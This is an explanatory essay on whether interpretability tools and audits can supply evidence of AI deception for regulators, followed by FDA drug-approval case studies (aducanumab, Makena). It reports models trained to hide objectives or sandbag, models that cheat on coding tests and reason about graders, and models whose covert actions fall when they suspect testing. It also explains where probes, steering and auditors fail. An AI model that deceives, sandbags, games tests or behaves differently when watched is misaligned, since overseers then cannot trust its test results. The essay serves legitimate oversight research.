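A probe detects one thing the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to break activations into a full list of components. One half converts *h* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. The other half multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed vector, called a feature, and adds the results to approximate *h*. The network is trained to make this approximation close while using few features. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly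 and label it, for example as "AI regulation". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the labelling as the slowest stage and one where the process becomes less reliable.

One way to test a sparse autoencoder is to replace a language model's internal activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features of that time evidently missed much of what the models were using. Each feature's label also needs to be tested on whether it predicts when the feature will activate on texts that the labeller never saw.

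A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in plain English instead of listing features. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the pair together to make the rebuilt activation, *ĥ*, as close as possible to the original, *h*. They score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

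Developers already use these tools to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

Plain English descriptions are easy to believe because they are easy to read, but the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and a partly false description can do that. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports experiments with extra training to reduce unsupported claims. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, called text inversion, which is that the verbalizer may only be inferring the text the model was processing and paraphrasing it. If so,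 an auditor could learn as much by reading the transcript.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states this point formally. A monitor with access to activations can outperform one limited to transcripts only where the activations contain information that the text does not. A fair test therefore needs secrets that never appear in the text. Researchers have made models that hint at a secret word but never say it, and then checked whether the verbalizer names the word. A clever reader might still guess the word from the hints, so the comparison should include a reader who sees only the transcripts.

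### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher picks a vector *v* and replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv* as the model runs, where *α* sets the strength and direction of the change. The vector can be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would produce. They then identified a single feature connected with refusal and pushed the activations away from it, and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The model had therefore kept the knowledge, and the refusal feature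 was helping to suppress it. The accuracy figures don't show whether the model was withholding the answers on purpose.

To validate a steering result, a researcher should check that a stronger push has a larger effect, that a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect, and that the model can still do unrelated tasks. The researcher should also steer models that lack the suspected trait. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. An authority that presented such a confession as evidence would be making a serious mistake.

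### The hidden-objective audit of 2025

The best test of these methods is whether people who use them can find something others have hidden. At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early test of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its own training had never rewarded. They then trained it to conceal this objective.

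Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams, and the result is often cited as a success for interpretability. But those teams also attacked the model with prompts and searched its training data, which contained documents about the flaws it had learned to exploit. Because the same teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much access to the weights contributed. The game also tested only one model, which did have a problem to find, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported a problem in a model without one.

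### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test in 2026. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two methods to train the model not to disclose it, which made 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

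| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tester supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | The agent reads about earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
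| Honesty steering | The tester alters the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to internals. Each uses another language model to write a variety of prompts, and without that model the tools did no better than chat. Methods that used internals raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

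Examining internals can still be useful in an audit. The agent often had good evidence but misread it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have seen the connection. In another case, the tools made a large difference. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

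An authority might need the developer's cooperation even to use black-box tools, because developers often do not let customers use raw text completion or write the start of the model's answer.

Newer methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, could identify the purpose of a model's extra training before the model had generated any text. Their method beat a black-box baseline at detecting one kind of misalignment but fell short of the best existing ways to compare models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual units of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods meant to remove dangerous hacking knowledge from a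 model, and found that most appeared to hide it instead. An authority would want to know this before accepting a company's claim that a capability was gone. To use these comparison methods, it would need the earlier version of the model as well as the one on sale.

### A test with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden fault, so the benchmark measures missed faults but not false positives. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, designed a game that measures both kinds of error in detecting sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during a test.

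One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the team could prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given them odd behaviours to make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag.

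The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. In a second round, which took 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single test question with its correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

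An authority that can briefly fine-tune a model and then measure its capabilities may be able to make a finding about them without determining whether the model was sandbagging. This requires permission to fine-tune the model but no theory of its internals. Taylor and colleagues caution that the method may work better on models trained to hide a capability until given a password. Models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals may be harder to train out of it.

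### What a flag is worth

Suppose a much better probe caught 95 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of honest ones, and that 2 per cent of models were deceptive. Out of 1,000 models, the probe would flag 19 of the 20 deceptive ones and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 19 of the 68 flagged models, or 28 per cent, would be deceptive, so an authority that treated every flag as a finding of deception would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

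The answer depends heavily on how common deception is, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Share of models that are deceptive | Chance that a flagged model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 40% | 93% |

In the last row, two in five models are guilty, the same proportion as in the sandbagging game. A probe that looked excellent in such a game could still be wrong most of the time in practice.

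Nobody knows the real base rate of deceptive models. Researchers choose the rate in their experiments, but measuring it elsewhere would require a test that already worked, and the known cases include only the models that somebody caught. There are also few frontier models, and each developer's models have similar training, so they are closer to a few related groups than a large random sample. The rate also depends on the definition of a deceptive model, such as whether it includes one that deceives only in one rare situation.

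Developers have to rely on indirect arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, based partly on experience with earlier models. That experience supports this conclusion only to the extent that the tests on those earlier models would have caught such misalignment.

The 95 and 5 per cent figures are just as hard to obtain. Taylor and colleagues used ten models and one team of investigators across their practice and final games, which they say is too few to estimate error rates. Because *n* failed attempts rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, a probe would have to be tested on about 60 honest models without a false alarm before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of such models.

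A flag can still justify a closer look. If a second test had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have an 88 per cent chance of being deceptive. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test should be a different kind, such as a search of the training data.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness sometimes appears in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It can also be present in the model's activations without appearing in the text, and developers have begun to measure this.

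Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) collects several figures on evaluation awareness. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, it found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8 per cent and, using probes and a verbalizer, unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent. In separate work, natural language autoencoders detected signs of awareness in a model 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

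Later figures are higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

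The figures of 6.5, 16 and 43 per cent can't be read as a trend, because the methods and definitions differ. The 43 per cent also depends on a judge's reading of the evidence. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An authority needs that estimate more than the prevalence, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't weaken the evidence if the model would behave the same way without it.

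Experiments can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In work with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often the model then took covert actions. Removing its remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. For this model, a test that it recognised could make covert actions look roughly half as common as they were.

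Some experiments of this kind need no special access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and it used a single artificial task that tempts models to cheat. But it suggests that two versions of a product released close together can differ greatly in how far regulators can trust their test results.

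Apollo Research concludes that outside testers need more than black-box access. It asks for the raw chain of thought, the right to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. If a developer steers its model to reduce evaluation awareness during its own tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, outside testers should be able to do the same. More generally, outside testers should get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the outside testers do not need it.

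Apollo's business is testing models for deception, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument is mostly sound. Telling a model that it is being tested is easy, but steering may be the only practical way to convince a suspicious model that it isn't. Anthropic has reason to agree about the danger. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a less complete record.

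Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box result. The small change in Fable 5.1 is a tentative counterexample. The o3 experiment required access to the model's written reasoning but not to its activations. An authority could ask for the raw reasoning first, since it is easier for a company to hand over and for officials to read. Activations would still matter for any model whose written reasoning seldom reveals that awareness.

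Steering also makes test results harder to interpret. If a steered model misbehaves more, that may be how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed, or the steering may have damaged something else in the model. Testers can separate these explanations only with the controls that any steering experiment needs, such as steering with random vectors of the same size.

### The dispute over neurons

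An authority that relies on a model's internals will have to say what it examined, and researchers disagree about what the basic unit of analysis should be. The obvious candidate is the neuron, which in a language model calculates one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer.

Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that reacted both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, a neuron's activity is ambiguous, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. Much of the field has used such tools since 2023.

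In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, but now thinks it showed ordinary generalisation. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the halves in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

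In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in one open model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This is the right kind of validation, because a wrong description would fail it. However, the 95 per cent comes from comparisons with random text, and passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test.

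Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to have two meanings, but it adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. But they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so reading one neuron at a time will not reveal everything the model knows.

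The main published objection is that a large model's whole calculation might be too long for anybody to follow, even if each neuron is readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each fragment of text, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The models that authorities most need to examine have unpublished designs. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results hold for those designs, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, who nevertheless expects at least some of the work to transfer.

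Both sides accept that strong activations often have a meaning people can state. They disagree about whether to look for that meaning in the neurons or in a second network trained to approximate them. If a regulator found that a "deception feature" was active, the company could easily reply by citing published researchers who think such features describe the approximation better than the model. If the finding named a neuron instead, the company could raise the objection about size.

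Preferred methods also go out of date quickly, and a regulation that had named the favoured method of 2025 would already look dated. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called sparse autoencoders "likely one of the most promising interpretability techniques". By December 2026 Lindsey was reporting that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its aim of fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within 18 months.

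An authority can avoid taking a side by basing its finding on what a method can do. It could require blind tests of the method on models with known faults and on honest models, and publish the error rate for each. It could then report that changing a particular activation changed a particular behaviour. A company could check and dispute that finding whichever unit its own researchers prefer. No published method has yet passed such a test on enough models to give reliable error rates, so for now internal evidence is better suited to deciding what to investigate than to being the sole basis of a finding.

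## Two FDA drug decisions: aducanumab and Makena

Drug regulators have relied on indirect evidence for decades, and some of their mistakes are well documented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes approves a drug because it changes a measurement, such as the amount of a protein in the brain, before anyone knows whether it helps patients. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on this basis, against the advice of its own statisticians. In 2023 it withdrew approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, four years after a large trial found no benefit.

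### Accelerated approval and surrogate endpoints

For ordinary approval, a company must show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, which can take many years. Since 1992 FDA has also offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. This lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must also run a confirmatory trial of the outcome itself, often while patients are already taking the drug.

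The law requires the effect on the surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, notes that neither Congress nor FDA has said how likely that is. FDA's drug centre had approved 307 drugs through accelerated approval by the end of 2023. Each approval required someone to decide how much doubt to accept given how ill the patients were, which is a policy choice as well as a scientific one.

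A drug's total effect on a patient can be written as *βΔ* + *γ*, where *Δ* is the change in the surrogate, *β* is the benefit to the patient per unit of that change, and *γ* is the effect of everything else the drug does. A trial that measures only the surrogate reveals *Δ*, but not *β* or *γ*. If the surrogate is a by-product of the disease, *β* may be zero, and *γ* may be harmful. *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* adds that a surrogate can also fail because a disease can harm patients by routes that bypass the surrogate.

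The classic failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. For the main comparison, they took the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or get a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

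The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, which were the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but doctors could not infer from that correlation what would happen when they suppressed the beats with a particular drug.

### Two identical trials of aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe amyloid helps cause the disease, although several earlier drugs that targeted it had failed. Biogen tested aducanumab in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, on which a higher score is worse.

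In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after an interim analysis predicted failure. The analysis assumed that the drug would have about the same effect in each trial, and pooled the two to forecast the final results. But the interim data favoured the high dose in EMERGE and the placebo in ENGAGE, so the two largely cancelled out. When Biogen later redid the forecast separately for each trial, the high dose had a 59 per cent chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE. Under the rules set in advance, the trials would have continued if Biogen had used the separate forecasts.

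More data had come in by the time the trials stopped, and the final results conflicted. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points (22 per cent) less than those on placebo over 78 weeks. In ENGAGE, they declined 0.03 points more. About 35 per cent of high-dose patients in each trial developed brain swelling that showed up on scans, usually without symptoms.

Biogen attributed ENGAGE's failure to dosing. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes how the company raised the maximum dose partway through for people with a gene that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. ENGAGE had enrolled patients sooner, so fewer of them received the full dose for long. The ENGAGE patients who received the most aducanumab seemed to do about as well as those in EMERGE. The explanation is plausible, and the drug did clear somewhat less amyloid in ENGAGE. But Biogen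 arrived at it after seeing the results, and researchers who search through the subgroups of a failed trial will often find one that did well.

The simplest way to combine two runs of the same experiment is to average them. Weighting each trial by its precision gives a benefit of about 0.18 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.39 points better to 0.03 points worse. The result is compatible with a small benefit or no benefit.

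### The votes of November 2020

FDA can put a difficult question to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice it does not have to follow. On 6 November 2020 it convened its committee on nervous system drugs. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports the committee's four votes.

| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
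| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the trials, can EMERGE serve as the primary evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Several members objected to the first question. Michael Gold, the panel's non-voting industry representative, asked how anyone could "divorce the two studies from each other" when their designs were identical. FDA's statistician, Tristan Massie, had written that there was no compelling evidence that the drug slowed the disease and called for another trial. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, complained that FDA's presentation gave the same conclusions as Biogen's and that Massie had not been allowed to present his own analysis.

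The third vote, which mattered most, was on the drug's effect on amyloid and other signs of the disease. Fewer than half the members thought the evidence was strong. Nobody asked them whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients. Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neuroscience office, told the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

### A new reason for approval

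Seven months later FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, traces how FDA's reasoning changed. FDA had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal expert council responded unfavourably to that plan, and within three weeks officials were telling Biogen that they might use accelerated approval instead. FDA did not put the new plan to the council or to the advisory committee. FDA's 2018 guidance, then still in force, stated that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit.

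BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, found from internal memos that every FDA office reviewing the application except the statisticians' had favoured approval. The clinical reviewers thought EMERGE "exceptionally persuasive" and believed they could explain away ENGAGE's results. When senior officials met on 26 April, only the head of biostatistics argued for rejection.

Their case for amyloid as a surrogate rested on comparing groups of patients. Across aducanumab's trials, the groups that lost more amyloid tended to decline less, and an unpublished FDA review of six other amyloid drugs found a similar pattern. This is the right kind of evidence, because a surrogate is useful to a regulator only if treatments that change it more also help patients more. But there were few groups to compare, and patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group lost a large amount of amyloid yet declined as fast as those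 on placebo. The relationship was also weaker among individual patients than among groups.

Dunn (2021) explained the decision in a letter to the committee's chairman, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. He described a "rigorous, science-based approach" that also took account of the "tremendous unmet medical need". The need was a good reason to accept more doubt about the drug, but it had no bearing on whether amyloid predicts decline. Dunn was open about considering it, but he did not say how likely FDA thought a benefit was, so readers cannot tell how much the decision rested on the data and how much on sympathy for patients with no alternative.

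The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest at the approval of aducanumab. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

### The working group with Biogen

The House investigation also found that FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. More than 40 of these were meetings of a joint working group set up to reanalyse the trials. The full number is unknown because FDA did not keep a complete record. One FDA reviewer said Biogen kept the working group's minutes and emailed them to the agency.

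FDA and Biogen then wrote a single briefing document for the advisory committee. FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, all for cancer drugs on which its staff broadly agreed. During drafting, FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by FDA into Biogen's part of the document. The committee therefore read at least one passage of FDA's views as Biogen's.

The statisticians had taken part in the working group at first. After they raised doubts in the autumn of 2019, their colleagues stopped inviting them. They first saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had begun drafting it.

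An internal FDA review, finished a week before the approval, defended most of this. It concluded that working closely with Biogen was appropriate because patients had so few treatments, but that the joint document was a mistake when FDA's own offices disagreed. The first conclusion is partly reasonable, because Biogen held the data and knew the trials best, and two conflicting trials needed careful joint study. But FDA committed to the collaboration before the analyses that might have justified it, and Dunn had described EMERGE as possibly "a home run".

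FDA's own statisticians had full access to the data and disagreed with the company, but the officials in charge gave their view less weight and less room. This differs from the usual idea of expertise capture, in which an agency knows too little to disagree with a company. Hiring independent experts will not protect an AI testing body if the managers who work with the developer can decide whether anybody hears from those experts.

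### Lecanemab and donanemab

Aducanumab's defenders can point to two other antibodies that clear amyloid and later slowed decline in large trials. The table compares their results with those of aducanumab's high-dose groups.

| Drug and trial | Patients | Decline over about 18 months, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 1,638 | 0.39 points less (22%) |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 1,647 | 0.03 points more (2%) |
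| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | 0.45 points less (27%) |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 | 0.70 points less (29%) |

FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and converted it to ordinary approval later that year, after Clarity AD confirmed a benefit. Donanemab received ordinary approval in 2024. The trials behind these approvals make it considerably more likely that clearing amyloid slows the disease, and that the officials who backed the surrogate in 2021 were right about the biology. Smaller trials of both drugs had given encouraging results by 2021, and FDA told the House investigators that it had relied on them. Some of those results came out after the committee met, which gave FDA a respectable reason to change its mind and also to go back to the committee, but it did not go back.

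The later results are weaker evidence about aducanumab itself, because a different antibody may clear a different amount of amyloid or have other effects, so both *Δ* and *γ* can change. Roche's antibody gantenerumab failed to slow decline in two large trials in 2022, but it also cleared less amyloid than Roche expected.

Doctors also disagree about whether the benefit is worth having. A difference of half a point on an 18-point scale is hard to notice in one person, and these drugs too can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. European regulators at first refused to approve lecanemab in 2024. *The controversy around anti-amyloid antibodies for treating Alzheimer's disease* quotes the geneticist John Hardy, who says many critics have moved from denying that amyloid drugs could work to calling them too dangerous. In the same paper, Robert Howard, a critic of the drugs, replies that FDA's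 decision on aducanumab lowered the standard for the ones that followed.

Howard's complaint fits eteplirsen better. FDA approved that drug in 2016 for a fatal muscle disease because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. FDA's review team thought the rise too small to predict a benefit, but the head of the drug centre overruled it. Eight years later, the trial meant to confirm the benefit had still not done so. HHS OIG found that FDA had meanwhile approved three more drugs with similar effects on the same protein. One reviewer saw no clear evidence that the effect was large enough but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Lecanemab, by contrast, had to pass its own trial.

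In 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved studies. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so no one will find out whether the drug works. FDA never reversed its finding, but insurers and hospitals had in effect overruled it by declining to pay for the drug or to give it to patients.

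### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena is a synthetic hormone, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, given by weekly injection to pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. The evidence for it came from a trial published in 2003. The main result, reported in *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, was that 36.3 per cent of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent on placebo. The investigators had stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear.

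FDA treated early birth as a surrogate for the baby's health. Its reviewers were uneasy about the surrogate and about relying on one trial, and the application went through three rounds of review. The statistician eventually agreed to approval on the condition that a second trial would settle most of the remaining doubts. FDA approved Makena in 2011.

That trial, PROLONG, reported in 2019. Among 1,708 women, 11.0 per cent of those on the drug and 11.5 per cent of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, and babies in the drug group were no healthier. Unlike the drugs in CAST, which changed the surrogate but harmed patients, Makena did not change even the surrogate. This suggests that the problem lay in the original trial, whose result PROLONG did not reproduce.

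The approval had made the second trial, PROLONG, harder to run. An American woman at risk could get Makena from her doctor, so she had little reason to join a trial in which she might get a placebo. Most of the women in PROLONG lived in other countries and had a lower risk of premature birth. The manufacturer could then argue that the result did not apply to the American women who most needed the drug. This argument had some merit, since the placebo groups in the two trials had very different rates of early birth. But a drug's maker can raise the same objection to almost any negative trial, and Makena's manufacturer would still have had to show that some identifiable group benefited.

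The advisory committee voted 9 to 7 in October 2019 to withdraw the approval, and FDA proposed withdrawal a year later. The manufacturer refused to withdraw the drug and asked for a hearing, which took another two years to arrange. In October 2022 a second panel heard both sides and voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies in April 2023, three and a half years after the first vote. The earlier eight-year wait for PROLONG's results was longer but attracted less attention.

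The law allowed FDA to withdraw Makena's accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial failed to verify the benefit, so the agency did not have to prove that the drug was useless. But FDA still carried most of the burden in practice, because the approval stayed in force until it had completed the whole procedure. The manufacturer gained from every month of delay because it could keep selling the drug while it disputed the evidence, and patients or their insurers kept paying for weekly injections that probably did nothing.

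*Progesterone Exposure in Pregnancy, Obstetric Stabilization, and Developmental Outcomes* warns against drawing broad conclusions from Makena's withdrawal. The withdrawal applies to one synthetic hormone and provides little evidence about natural progesterone, which has a different structure and acts differently in the body.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Makena was an extreme case, but slow confirmatory trials were common. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in September 2022, found that more than a third of the applications with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

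That December, Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. This addresses Makena's recruitment problem, because patients are easier to enrol before they can get the drug outside the trial. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a quicker procedure, in which the company receives notice and an explanation, can meet officials and can appeal in writing. It also told FDA to set up an internal council of senior officials to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent.

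The council met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report that gave no details of its policy discussions. The inspector general reviewed 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval and found serious concerns about three (aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena). It recommended that FDA define which kinds of application must go to the council, but FDA declined. Officials can therefore still settle a dispute without consulting the council, just as they did not consult the advisory committee about aducanumab's surrogate endpoint.

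### How often FDA follows its committees

The FDA usually does what its advisers recommend. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied advisory committee votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with about 22 per cent of them. In roughly three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more cautious than the committee. Its approval of aducanumab, after ten votes against and none in favour, was therefore unusual both because it was less cautious than the committee and because the vote was so lopsided.

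The rate of disagreement may since have risen. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which FDA went against 3 of 7 votes in 2025 (43 per cent), compared with 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. The increase could be chance, because even if the underlying rate had stayed at 16 per cent, FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9 per cent of the time.

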